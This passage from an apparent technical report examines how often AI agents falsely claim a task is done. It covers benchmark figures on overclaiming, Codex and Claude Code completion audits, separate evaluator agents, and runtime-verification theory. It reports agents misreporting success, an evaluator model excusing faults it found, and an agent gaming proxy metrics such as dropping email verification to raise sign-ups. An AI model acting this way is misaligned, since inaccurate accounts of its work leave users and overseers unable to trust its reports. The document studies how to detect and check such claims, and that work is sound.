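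Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra as a checker that could search the record of the agent's work. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent of them, and 79 per cent of its alarms were correct. With a procedure based on the types in the table, those figures rose to 87 and 91 per cent. The low scores of Advani's judges may therefore not apply to a newer model that can search the full record. However, the two studies differ too much to measure any improvement, and Yang and colleagues warn that their own annotations may share errors with the checker.

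Their conversations come from public projects whose developers chose to publish their logs, so the 37 per cent may not hold for company code. Claims that the annotators could not resolve did not count towards that figure.

### Reaching the goal without reporting it

Because Chen and colleagues score the goal and the report separately, their household-robot test, VIGIL, also shows how often agents leave finished work open. They ran 20 models through the same 1,000 episodes. An agent sees one camera image per step, receives no signal that an action worked, and must end with a report such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed". The two scores for each episode are

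W = 1 if the goal holds when the episode ends, and 0 otherwise

B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent has submitted a report that matches the true state, and 0 otherwise

The table gives the number of episodes out of 1,000 for five of the models.

| Model | Goal reached (W = 1) | Reached and correctly reported (B = 1) | Reached, no report | False success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
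| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 4 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, but InternVL then failed to report success in half of those episodes, usually because it kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, rarely left finished work open but falsely claimed success in 65 per cent of all episodes. A benchmark that recorded only B would give InternVL and Claude similar scores, 17 and 21 per cent, although they need opposite corrections.

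False successes made up about 53 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and 43 per cent of GPT-5.4's, but Gemini made fewer false claims of success overall because it failed less often.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 25 simulated tasks, such as stacking bowls, in which the agent writes code to control a two-armed robot. Each combination of model and harness attempted every task three times. An agent can end an attempt by stating whether it succeeded, and a hidden program checks the result. An overclaim is a claim of success on a failed attempt, and an underclaim is a claim of failure on a successful one.

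| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful attempts** | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Correct claim | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Underclaim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Failed attempts** | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Correct claim | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Overclaim | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

Claude Opus 5 overclaimed on 34 per cent of its failed attempts with the benchmark's own harness and on 27 per cent with Claude Code. The rate was lower with Claude Code because more attempts reached a limit on tool calls or robot time before the model made any claim. Among failed attempts in which it did make a claim, it overclaimed 48 per cent of the time with either harness.

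GPT-6 Astra overclaimed on 3 of the 17 failed attempts in which it made a claim. That is a better record, but the sample is so small that a few more errors would change the rate a lot. Lyu and colleagues also tested Astra only with Codex, so they cannot separate the model's effect from the harness's.

The 675 attempts across all nine combinations included 74 overclaims and 2 underclaims. Another 354 attempts ended with no claim, and almost all of these had run into a limit. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, so its single overclaim is weak evidence about its honesty.

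Astra's lower rate is not evidence that agents in general have become more honest since the models in Advani's study, because the tasks and the rules for counting silence differ. A stronger model also fails on different, probably harder tasks.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

One explanation is that the agent misreads the state of the world. Chen and colleagues tested this fairly directly with episodes in which the agent only has to report the state of an object that is visible from the start. In one episode with a closed microwave, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reported "closed", while Doubao-Seed-1.8, starting from the same image, reported "open". Across all 125 such episodes, GPT-5.4 had the object in view at the end in 93 per cent but reported its state correctly in only 72 per cent.

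In VIGIL, 65 to 88 per cent of false success reports across ten models came when the agent had made no progress, neither moving closer to the target nor changing any relevant object. Misreading is a less obvious explanation for these reports. Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent may instead report success as a default way to end the episode, whatever the evidence. They note that their test records only behaviour and cannot distinguish this from misjudgement.

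They tested whether trouble with movement was to blame by telling agents when an object was too far away or a path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reached the goal in 13.9 percentage points more episodes, and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, and it more often ended without any report. InternVL3.5-38B still left finished work open about as often as before. Trouble with movement therefore explains some of the poor results but not these two behaviors.

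The researchers also removed two warnings against claiming success on appearances alone. Overall B scores changed by at most 4.8 points across 20 open-weight models and variants, so those warnings were not the main cause of the pattern. The researchers did not run this test on the closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Coding agents often infer too much from a partial check. In 56 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent treated a real edit or an intermediate test as proof that something larger worked. One agent tried to fix a plugin that had been hanging, then tested its start-up with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it, it hung again. These cases show that agents claimed more than their evidence supported, but nobody varied the checks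 available to the agents to see whether their claims changed.

Advani describes something similar in the written reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. This observation also comes from finished runs, and the written reasoning may not show what led to the claim of success.

Context anxiety, in which a model wraps up work early as it nears its context limit, has been tested only informally. Anthropic had added context resets to its harness to counter this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found them unnecessary when it ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness. The behavior therefore most likely disappeared because the models differ, but Anthropic published no rates for either one.

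## Checking that a task is finished

When an agent reports "all done", its users can ask it to recheck its work, have another model examine the work, query the new system, or open the records themselves. These methods differ mainly in how much of the evidence comes from the agent. The table starts with the method that relies most on the agent.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
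|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | Whatever the agent believes at the end of its work | "Done" | The agent is wrong or has not looked |
| The agent's own audit | The goal, and the files and test results the agent chooses to inspect | A list of requirements with evidence for each | The agent omits a requirement or accepts weak evidence |
| A second model reading the conversation | The goal, the agent's messages and the tool results | A verdict and a reason | The conversation lacks the decisive fact, or the model believes a confident claim |
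| A second model operating the product | The goal and the running product | A list of faults, often with scores | The model tests superficially or excuses the faults it finds |
| A program checking the final state | A written condition and the actual database or files | Pass or fail | The condition leaves something out |
| Acceptance by a person | Whatever that person looks at | Approval or corrections | The person reads only the agent's report, or has no time to test |

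The order reflects independence rather than accuracy, so a poorly written program can pass work that would have failed a careful audit. Independence is also easy to lose. For example, a manager who approves the migration after reading only the agent's summary is relying on the agent's statement.

A program can check most reliably that a task is finished when the correct final state is known in advance. For example, tau-bench, a test for customer-service agents, compares the database after a conversation with a correct version prepared beforehand, according to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026). Most real tasks have no correct version to compare against. A data migration comes close, because the old system shows what each new row should contain.

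### Codex's completion audit

When Codex Goals appeared, Willison noted that it seemed to consist mainly of prompts that the harness adds at the end of a turn. The prompt for continuing a Goal also includes instructions on how the model should check its work before marking the Goal complete.

*Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) described this completion audit in early May. The model must turn the objective into concrete deliverables, match each requirement to evidence, and inspect that evidence. It may not rely on proxy signals, which are results that often accompany success but don't prove it. For example, passing tests don't show that a Goal is complete if some of its requirements aren't covered by the tests.

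Under the version of the prompt in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, the model must treat completion as unproven and must not redefine success to fit the work it has already done. The audit must prove that the task is complete, not merely fail to find remaining work. Suppose supplier 12 has not confirmed anything, but the agent finds no objection from it in the mailbox. An audit that only looked for problems would pass the task, while one that requires proof would fail it.

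The audit also depends on how the user words the Goal. OpenAI's guide contrasts "improve performance" with a Goal to bring response times below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while the correctness tests still pass. Under the second wording, a result of 135 milliseconds fails, and so does a result below 120 milliseconds if a correctness test fails. If the benchmark can't run, Codex has to report that instead of claiming success.

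In a longer example from the guide, Codex tried to reproduce the results of *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper about trading strategies based on neural networks. The guide recommends a final report that lists the method, evidence, status and remaining uncertainty for each claim. One entry has the status "close approximate reproduction" because the original training data and random seeds are unavailable, a limitation that a single "complete" status for the whole Goal would have hidden.

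The audit's main weakness is still that the model checks its own work. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is confident it has reached the stopping condition. In the code that the Chinese-language analysis reproduces, the tool for marking a Goal complete takes only a status. The harness therefore receives no checklist from that call, and a model could apparently close the Goal without doing the audit.

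In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user reports that Codex called components complete without running the live acceptance test, and that tests labelled "integration" used only mocks, which are stand-ins for the real parts. This is one user's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. OpenAI's guide gives no figures for how often the audit prevents a false success.

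### Claude Code's goal evaluator

Claude Code's `/goal` command uses a separate evaluator model to check whether the goal has been met. The evaluator returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". If it returns "met", Claude Code clears the goal and adds an "achieved" entry to the transcript.

The evaluator reads only the conversation, so Anthropic's documentation advises users to choose conditions that Claude can prove by displaying output. For example, a condition can require every test in a certain folder to pass, because the evaluator can read the results once Claude has run the tests. A good condition also states how Claude should prove the result and what must not change along the way.

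For the supplier task, the condition might be "a query of the new system returns a row for each of the 12 suppliers, and each row matches the old record". The table lists the verdict the evidence would support in each of three cases.

| What Claude shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The sentence "all 12 records are in the new system" | Not yet met, because there is no query result |
| A query result with ten matching rows | Not yet met, because suppliers 10 and 11 are missing |
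| A script's output, "12 of 12 match" | Met, unless the evaluator notices that the script compares nothing |

In the third case, the tool output in the conversation is real but worthless. The evaluator would have to read the script to find the flaw. A fresh model makes the judgement more independent, but the evidence still comes from the agent. In Advani's false-success study, judges that read finished runs did little better than guessing.

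Some evaluators receive even less text. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes Hermes, an agent whose judge model checks only the agent's last response against the goal. If the agent claims in that response that all 12 records are in place, the judge cannot compare the claim with an "access denied" error from an hour earlier. Claude Code's evaluator can make that comparison if the error is still in the conversation it receives.

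In Claude Code, the `/goal` command is a shortcut for a Stop hook, an automatic check that runs whenever Claude finishes a turn. A stronger check is a Stop hook in the settings file that runs a script instead of consulting a model. For the supplier task, the script could query the new system directly, so Claude would no longer choose the evidence. However, somebody has to write the script, and the hook applies to every session covered by that settings file.

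### Feature lists and a separate tester

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025) covers agents that build software over many sessions. In the first session, an initializer agent lists the features that the finished program needs. For a copy of the claude.ai website, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, the list had more than 200 features, each with test steps and an initial status of `passes: false`. One entry, given in a summary of the post also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, requires a "new chat" button to create a fresh conversation. Its test begins by opening the main interface and clicking the button.

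With this default, an untested feature stays on the list as failing. If the agents kept only a list of finished work, the feature would be missing from it, and an agent starting a new session with no memory of earlier ones might not notice.

Agents can still mark the list incorrectly. ZenML points out that the initializer and the later coding agent are the same system with different prompts, so the builder is still checking its own work. It also reports that agents often marked features complete after unit tests, which check small pieces of code, even though the interface was failing. An agent can also damage the list by overwriting it. According to a conference page from AI Engineer, the team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text.

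In March 2026 Anthropic published a design that separates building from testing. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the program, and an evaluator operates the running program through a browser. The evaluator tests the interface, the server's responses and the database. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree on a written contract that defines "done". The contract for the level editor of a video game-making program had 27 criteria. The evaluator also scores the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the stage fails if any of the four scores is below the threshold.

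The engineer who built this harness compared it with a single agent. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 and started from the same one-sentence request for the game maker. The single agent's program looked right at first, but when the engineer tried to play a game, the characters did not respond to input. The harness cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game that worked, although a character overlapped with a platform it had landed on and a wall was too high to jump.

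The comparison used one run of the single agent and one of the harness. Besides the evaluator, the harness had a planner, which expanded the request into 16 features over ten stages. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from testing.

With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the stages and had the evaluator test the program only after the generator had built it. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and $124 in tokens. In its first report, the evaluator praised the program but found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In its second, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound, which a screenshot would not have shown.

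The evaluator needed a lot of adjustment before it worked this well. In early runs, Claude found real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. The engineer went through several rounds of reading the logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revising the evaluator's instructions. The evaluator still missed faults in deeply nested features, and it could not judge the music properly because Claude cannot hear.

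The engineer concludes that a separate evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't reliably do a task alone. Opus 4.6 could reliably do more tasks alone than Opus 4.5, so these results are weak evidence of how much an evaluator would help later models.

### Changing only the evaluator's information

Park and Choi's July 2026 pilot isolates the evaluator's effect better because it changed only the evaluator and kept the agent, its tools and its task the same. The agent edited a website's landing page and sign-up process to get more simulated users to sign up. In each of six cycles, the agent proposed a change, which the evaluator either accepted or reversed.

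The first evaluator relied on the agent's report and accepted any edit that came with a reason. The second was an "in-band" judge, meaning it had only material from the agent's session. It was a stronger model than the agent and read the complete files, the proposed change and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default. The third was an external check that counted sign-ups and accepted a change only if the number rose. The agent could not access the counting system, which ran on a separate network.

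Each arrangement had three runs, with 18 proposed changes in total. The counts below are calculated from the rates Park and Choi report. The last two rows are averages over the runs, which started at 33.3 sign-ups.

| | Agent's own report | In-band judge | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that reduced sign-ups | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Helpful changes rejected | 0 | 3 | 0 |
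| Sign-ups at the highest point | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Sign-ups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups did not rise in 30 of them. In one run that relied on the agent's report, three useful edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added text about the site's popularity, an email field and a customer's testimonial, each of which sounded like standard marketing advice, and sign-ups fell to 91.

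The judge accepted five of the eight helpful changes and four of the ten that did not help. With so few changes, the difference between those rates could easily be due to chance. In one case the judge approved a new header and a list of benefits, which made the page larger and reduced sign-ups by 23. The judge could read the whole page, but nothing it read showed how the simulated users would react.

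The external check's rule guarantees that it accepts no harmful changes, so its record of accepting none is not a finding. A second task is more informative because the page had to meet five visible requirements, such as a form with an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge accepted no useless changes on this task, whereas half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report were useless. In an earlier version of the experiment, which cut off part of the judge's input, 17 per cent of the changes it accepted were useless. The judge therefore seems to have been competent when it could see the evidence.

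Park and Choi also tested whether the external check helped because the agent could learn from the sign-up figures it returned. When the check returned only "accepted" or "rejected", the final average was 110.0 sign-ups instead of 113.0, so most of the benefit probably came from keeping good changes and reversing bad ones.

The pilot used one agent model and one judge model, and the simulated users responded to only four features of the page. The researchers chose how much each feature mattered, and other choices would have changed the error rates. They also changed their main measure after registering it. The original measure counted only accepted changes that had exactly no effect, and all three evaluators scored zero on it. Real sign-ups would be harder to use, because they arrive late and vary by chance.

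An external check can also measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed a step that verified users' email addresses, the count rose by seven. The judge rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified sign-ups, and many businesses would agree.

### When a check repeats the agent's mistake

A test that inspects the real state can still pass on an unfinished task if the agent decides what to test. The agent works until it has met the goal as it understands it, then writes a test for that same goal. Passing the test shows that the user's goal is met only if meeting the agent's version of the goal guarantees meeting the user's.

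Suppose an agent is told to "get each supplier to confirm its bank details" and takes this to mean "ask each supplier to confirm its bank details". It writes to supplier 12, finds the message in the sent folder and reports success. The check correctly shows that the agent asked, but repeating it would not show whether the supplier had confirmed.

In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, Su Park (2026) found many errors of this kind in command-line tasks. Park works for Turing, which sells training and evaluation data. Ten combinations of model and harness attempted each of 45 hard tasks eight times, for a total of 3,600 attempts. The agents were responsible for 2,980 failures.

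Agents ran a check about as often in failed attempts (76.8 per cent) as in successful ones (76.4 per cent). In 65.4 per cent of the failures, the agent ran its own checks, read them as passing and declared success. The table divides the failures by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures (%) | Success claimed after a passing check (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the problem | 38.4 | 65 | The agent applied a correct medical rule to the wrong group of patients |
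| Left out a stated requirement | 28.8 | 60 | A deleted database entry came back, in a situation that none of the agent's 14 tests covered |
| Missed a numerical threshold | 22.1 | 77 | The agent checked a forecast for missing values but never calculated its error |
| Broke when operations overlapped or repeated | 9.0 | 67 | The agent got identical results from 100 runs, all of which divided the work in the same way |
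| Delivered no usable result | 1.8 | 0 | |

Self-checking may still be useful despite these figures. The count records only whether the agent ran a check, and an agent may have used a failed check to fix a mistake in an attempt that later succeeded. But given these figures, a user learns very little from hearing that the agent tested its work. The shares are probably higher than in ordinary work, because Turing selected its hardest tasks and had reviewed each one for a particular way to fail.

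Park suggests having someone else derive the requirements, or searching for cases that would disprove the agent's reading, but tested neither. The contracts in Anthropic's 2026 harness are a partial safeguard, since the evaluator reviews the generator's proposed tests before work begins. But both agents work from the planner's specification, so if the planner turned "confirm" into "ask", the evaluator might approve a test with the same mistake.

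For the supplier task, it would be safer for the purchasing department to write the check before the agent starts. The department should also try the check on a supplier that has received a message but not replied. If the check passes for that supplier, it is testing the wrong condition.

### Checking the twelve records

A check that the task is finished has to start from the 12 suppliers named in the original request. A program that checked the rows in the new system would find ten, all matching the old records, and report the task as finished. A program that took its list from the old system would look for only 11 suppliers, because record 11 no longer exists there.

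| Requirement | Check | Records that pass | Records that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The row exists in the new system | A program searches for each of the 12 suppliers | 1 to 9, 12 | 10, 11 |
| The fields match the old record | A program compares the fields one by one | 1 to 9, 12 | 10, 11 |
| The supplier has confirmed its bank details | A clerk reads the reply and compares the account number | 1 to 9 | 10, 11, 12 |

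The program should use a different account from the agent's. Otherwise, even after somebody had moved record 10, the program still couldn't read the original in the old system to compare the two. The export for the comparison should also come directly from the old system, since a file the agent prepared could contain its copying errors.

A program could check part of the third requirement by searching for mail from each supplier's registered address. But the search would also accept a reply that promises an answer next week or one that corrects the account number. It is worth having a clerk read the nine replies, since that takes only a few minutes and could prevent a payment to the wrong account.

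Seven of the 36 conditions fail, so "all done" is false. The harness should keep the task open and replace "all done" with a report that lists records 10, 11 and 12 and what each one needs.

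## Goals whose completion cannot be checked

A program or a clerk can check all 36 conditions in the supplier task. Suppose the purchasing manager adds an instruction that the company must never pay a supplier twice because of the move. The agent could do everything right and still be unable to show that it had succeeded, since a duplicate payment might go out next year.

| Why the check is missing | Supplier example | What could help |
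|---|---|---|
| No access to the evidence | Only the bank knows who owns the account that supplier 12 named | Access, or a question to somebody who has it |
| Lost source material | Somebody typed in record 11 from memory, and the original no longer exists for comparison | A backup, if there is one |
| An outcome in the future | The first payment from the new system reaches supplier 5 next month | Waiting |
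| A matter of taste | The letter to suppliers should sound friendly | Agreement on who decides |
| A claim about all cases | The company never pays a supplier twice because of the move | A counterexample can refute it; confirming it takes knowledge of how payments work |

Taste differs from the other four because more evidence doesn't settle a disagreement about it. Two people can read the same letter, overlook nothing and still disagree about whether it is friendly. Somebody can check whether the purchasing manager approves the letter, but approval is a different goal, and a letter the manager likes may still annoy the suppliers.

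### Three verdicts on an unfinished history

For claims about the future and about all cases, a field of computer science called runtime verification offers exact definitions. It studies monitors, which are programs that compare the events in a running system with a written property. A monitor sees only the beginning of a history that may go on indefinitely. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore give it three possible verdicts. If *u* is the sequence of events so far and φ is the property, the verdict is

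- **true** if every possible continuation of *u* satisfies φ
- **false** if no possible continuation of *u* satisfies φ
- **inconclusive** otherwise.

A monitor that follows these rules never has to withdraw a "true" or a "false". With only two verdicts, it would have to guess whenever later events could still make either one correct.

The table applies the rules to three properties. F means "at some moment from now on" and G means "at every moment from now on".

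| Property | Formula | Can watching confirm it? | Can watching refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At some moment, all 12 records exist in the new system | F(all 12 exist) | Yes | No |
| The company never pays a supplier twice because of the move | G(no such payment) | No | Yes |
| Every supplier who asks a question eventually gets an answer | G(question → F answer) | No | No |

A single query that finds all 12 rows confirms the first property permanently. If a colleague deletes row 4 the next day, the property still holds, because it requires only that all the rows exist at one moment. The company probably wants the rows to stay there, but no finite number of queries can confirm that. A dated version, such as "all 12 rows exist at 17:00 on Friday", can be confirmed or refuted at that time.

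Record 11 has disappeared from the old system, but monitoring still cannot refute the undated version, because the formula alone doesn't rule out that somebody will find a backup and load it tomorrow.

By contrast, one duplicate is enough to refute the rule against duplicate payments, provided that the move caused it and not, say, a clerk who entered an invoice twice. But after any number of correct payments, the next one could still be a duplicate, so the verdict stays inconclusive as long as no duplicate appears. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls a property like this one a "safety property", meaning that some finite history refutes it whenever it fails. A "guarantee property", such as the existence of the 12 rows, is one that some finite history confirms whenever it holds.

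The rule about answering questions belongs to neither group, because any history, however long, could still continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that breaks it. The company could answer every open question and never receive another, or a supplier could ask a question tomorrow that nobody ever answers. The monitor can therefore only ever return "inconclusive".

### When a property is monitorable

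In Bauer and colleagues' terms, a history is "ugly" for a property if no further events can lead to a verdict of true or false. They call a property monitorable if it has no ugly histories. The rule against duplicate payments is monitorable, because a duplicate could always occur and give a verdict of false. The rule about questions is not monitorable, because every history is ugly for it, including the empty one. Even for a monitorable property, a verdict may never come, although it always remains possible.

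Properties that no monitor can settle are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues took 97 usable formulas from a survey of specifications for real software and generated a monitor for each. For 43 of them (44 elsewhere in the paper), the monitor had a single state and always returned "inconclusive".

Amjad and colleagues use a weaker definition, calling a property weakly monitorable if at least one history leads to a verdict. Consider "the manager accepts the migration on day 2, or every question eventually gets an answer". If the manager accepts on day 2, the property is permanently true, but otherwise no amount of further watching can settle it. The property is therefore weakly monitorable but fails the stricter test. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) found no generally accepted definition. For a long agent task, the stricter definition seems more useful because a goal that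 was checkable at the start may become uncheckable partway through.

Amjad and colleagues conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for the rule about questions, which is right if a useful monitor must reach a final verdict. But people often need such rules, so Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, split "inconclusive" into "possibly true" and "possibly false". If supplier 3 asks a question on Tuesday and gets a reply on Wednesday, the verdict changes from possibly true to possibly false on Tuesday and back on Wednesday. The monitor therefore shows whether any question is outstanding, which a manager may care about more than a final verdict. However, it doesn't show how long a question has been waiting, so the verdict is the same after a minute as after several months.

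Claude Code's goal evaluator also has three verdicts, but none of them fits an ugly history, in which no further turn could settle whether the goal is met. If the condition is that every supplier who ever asks a question gets an answer, "met" would be premature, and "impossible" would wrongly suggest that the company cannot answer its suppliers. The remaining verdict, "not yet met", gives the agent another turn, so the agent could keep working until it reached some other limit.

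### When the monitor cannot see the evidence

The three verdicts above assume that the monitor observes every relevant event. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), cover the case where an observer sees only some events. The observer then knows that a property is true only if it holds in every run of the system consistent with what the observer has seen.

In one of Bollig's examples, the observer can't see an error directly, but a visible signal follows every error two steps later, so the observer always finds out. In another, runs with and without an error look identical from outside, so the observer never finds out. In a third, the signal always comes eventually but may take any length of time.

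A wrong account number for supplier 12 could produce all three situations. If the bank returns any payment where the name and account don't match, the agent soon learns of the mistake. If the bank pays whoever owns the account, and the agent hears from nobody else, it can't tell a wrong number from a right one. If the supplier eventually complains, the agent learns of the mistake, but at an unpredictable time. In the second case waiting achieves nothing, so the agent needs another source of evidence. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives monitors a separate verdict for a property that no continuation can satisfy or violate, given what the monitor can observe. An agent's harness could stop polling and ask for access when it receives such a verdict.

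Bollig's approach also shows how somebody can confirm a claim about all cases. Because the observer considers only the runs that the system allows, knowledge about the system can exclude some futures. If the payment software refuses to pay the same invoice twice, and nobody can switch that rule off, then the company will not pay any invoice twice. This conclusion rests on the rule rather than on a long record of correct payments, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. For example, if the migration gives an old invoice a new number, the software will treat it as new and pay it again.

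### The Deep Hedging reproduction

When Codex tried to reproduce the finance paper in OpenAI's guide, *Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Gonon and colleagues, 2018), source material had been lost. *Deep Hedging* trained neural networks to trade so as to offset the risk of having sold options, which here are contracts whose payout depends on a later share price. The networks adjusted their holdings once a day over 30 trading days in a simulated market, and the paper compared them with a hedge calculated from the market model itself.

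The main test used the Heston model, in which both the share price and its volatility vary at random. For an option on a share that starts at 100, the model gives a reference price of 1.69. The networks then had to minimise the average loss over the worst outcomes. The price with compensation for risk was 1.94 when these were the worst half of outcomes and 3.49 when they were the worst 1 per cent.

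OpenAI recommends giving Codex the Goal of producing the strongest reproduction of the paper that the available materials allow, rather than simply reproducing it. The Goal also includes a report that separates reproduced mechanics, approximate results from newly trained networks, claims that are still blocked, and remaining uncertainty. The table sorts Codex's work into these categories.

| Group | Results | Basis |
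|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The pricing and hedging calculations, the Heston reference price, and the slope relating prices to transaction costs in the simpler Black-Scholes model | Codex rebuilt the calculations |
| Approximate | The hedges for different attitudes to risk, with their histograms and charts; the tests with Heston transaction costs and with more assets | Codex trained new networks |
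| Blocked | An exact replay of the original training | The paper doesn't supply the random seeds, simulated price paths, checkpoints (saved states of the networks) or other training data |

The reference price follows from the model and its published settings, so a second program should produce about 1.69. The 1.94 also depends on training, because the paper's networks started from random values and learned from randomly generated price paths. If a new network produced 1.97, the gap might come from chance or from a mistake in the reconstruction. Codex could estimate the effect of chance by training several networks from different seeds, but this would not recover the original run.

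The guide's sample report entry, marked "close approximate reproduction", keeps this distinction. Its claim is that the trained networks come close to the model's own hedge when trading is free, and its evidence is price checks, histograms and charts of the hedge. A reader who doubts the word "close" can check that evidence.

The example shows how to report uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether Codex does so accurately. The guide's text doesn't give the prices that Codex's networks produced or describe anyone else checking the labels. "Strongest" is also a claim about every possible reproduction, and somebody could always produce a stronger one later. "Blocked" may be the right word if it means needing outside help, since the original researchers may still have the files, but the guide doesn't mention asking them.

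### What to do with such a goal

One option is to replace the goal with a proxy, a related condition that somebody can check, and to state that it is a proxy. For the duplicate payments, the proxy might be that no invoice number appears twice among the payments of the first 60 days. If users allow proxy evidence, OpenAI advises them to define in the Goal how Codex should label it.

The proxy can pass when the goal fails. Suppose the old system paid invoice 4471 and the new one pays it again as INV-4471. The supplier has been paid twice, but no invoice number repeats. An agent told to meet the proxy might cause this itself by adding the prefix to avoid a repeated number. The summary that reaches the finance director may also change "no repeated invoice numbers in 60 days" to "no duplicate payments", which hides the fact that only a proxy was checked.

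Scheduling a later check works when the outcome will be known by then, as with supplier 5's first payment. A deadline can also make an open-ended promise easier to check. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a promise to respond within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety property. The promise "Every supplier gets an answer within five working days" is broken as soon as one supplier has waited longer. If it covers only questions that arrive before the end of December, the company will know by mid-January whether it kept the promise. However, a good answer on the sixth working day counts as a failure.

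A clean result on the chosen date is little evidence of what will happen afterwards. Some suppliers invoice once a year, so a check after 60 days would miss their duplicates. What can be concluded from a monitor's silence also depends on the property being checked. If a monitor with full access ran for ever and never reported a duplicate, there would be none. But if the same monitor checked the promise to answer questions, it would return "inconclusive" for ever, whether or not anybody was answering them, because the promise has no deadline.

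Instead of waiting, the manager could accept the remaining uncertainty. After 60 clean days and a look at the payment software's rules, that may be sensible, particularly if keeping the old system running is expensive. But the decision doesn't make a duplicate any less likely. The record should therefore read "accepted by the purchasing manager on 3 March; later payments unchecked", because "confirmed" would suggest that somebody had found proof. If the agent asks only "May I close this task?", the manager may also say yes without considering what nobody has checked.

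Leaving the goal open makes sense if evidence may still arrive, as with supplier 12's reply. But A2A and MCP have no state for unconfirmed work, so the entry may be marked "working" when no one is working on it. In Codex, an active Goal can also keep starting turns that use up the budget without making progress toward an answer. Without a review date, the goal could stay open for a year while a real duplicate goes unnoticed.

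## Deciding when to ask a human

A person can often settle what an agent cannot check or decide for itself, but each question interrupts someone, and the answer may take a day. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the agent is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

### A threshold for asking

Let *p* be the chance that the agent succeeds alone and *q* the chance that it succeeds with help. Let *V* be the value of success, *L* the loss from a wrong result and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. The expected values are

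acting alone: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*

asking first: *qV* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *c*

Asking is better when (*q* − *p*)(*V* + *L*) > *c*, which means when

*p* < *q* − *c*/(*V* + *L*)

Suppose two suppliers have nearly the same name, and the agent is 85 per cent sure which one sent a letter with new bank details. Let *q* = 0.95, *c* = 20 and *V* = 100. *L* might be 300 if a mismatch would lead the company to pay the wrong account. It is 0 if a clerk checks every account number before the first payment and can discard a wrong entry at no cost.

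| Loss from a wrong result | Threshold | Value of acting alone at *p* = 0.85 | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.90 | 40 | 60 | Ask |
| 0 | 0.75 | 85 | 75 | Act |

The agent is equally sure in both rows, so an instruction such as "ask when you are unsure" would not help it decide what to do.

The rule assumes that the agent's estimate of *p* is calibrated, meaning that it succeeds in about 80 per cent of the cases where it estimates 80 per cent. Suppose it estimates 95 per cent but succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. With *L* = 300, it would act alone and lose 20 on average, whereas asking would have gained 60.

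The rule also assumes that somebody will answer and that *q* and *c* are the same for every question. A clerk who has answered thirty questions that day may approve the next one without reading it, which lowers *q*. If nobody is available, the agent can still stop and report honestly, which has a value of zero here. With *L* = 300, stopping is better than acting alone whenever *p* is below 0.75.

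The calculation doesn't apply when the agent lacks permission, as with record 10, because its chance of success doesn't affect whether it is allowed to act.

### Updating the estimate during the work

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) extends this kind of rule to a model that revises its estimate as it works. A small "junior" model starts each task and can hand it at any step to a larger "senior" model, not to a person.

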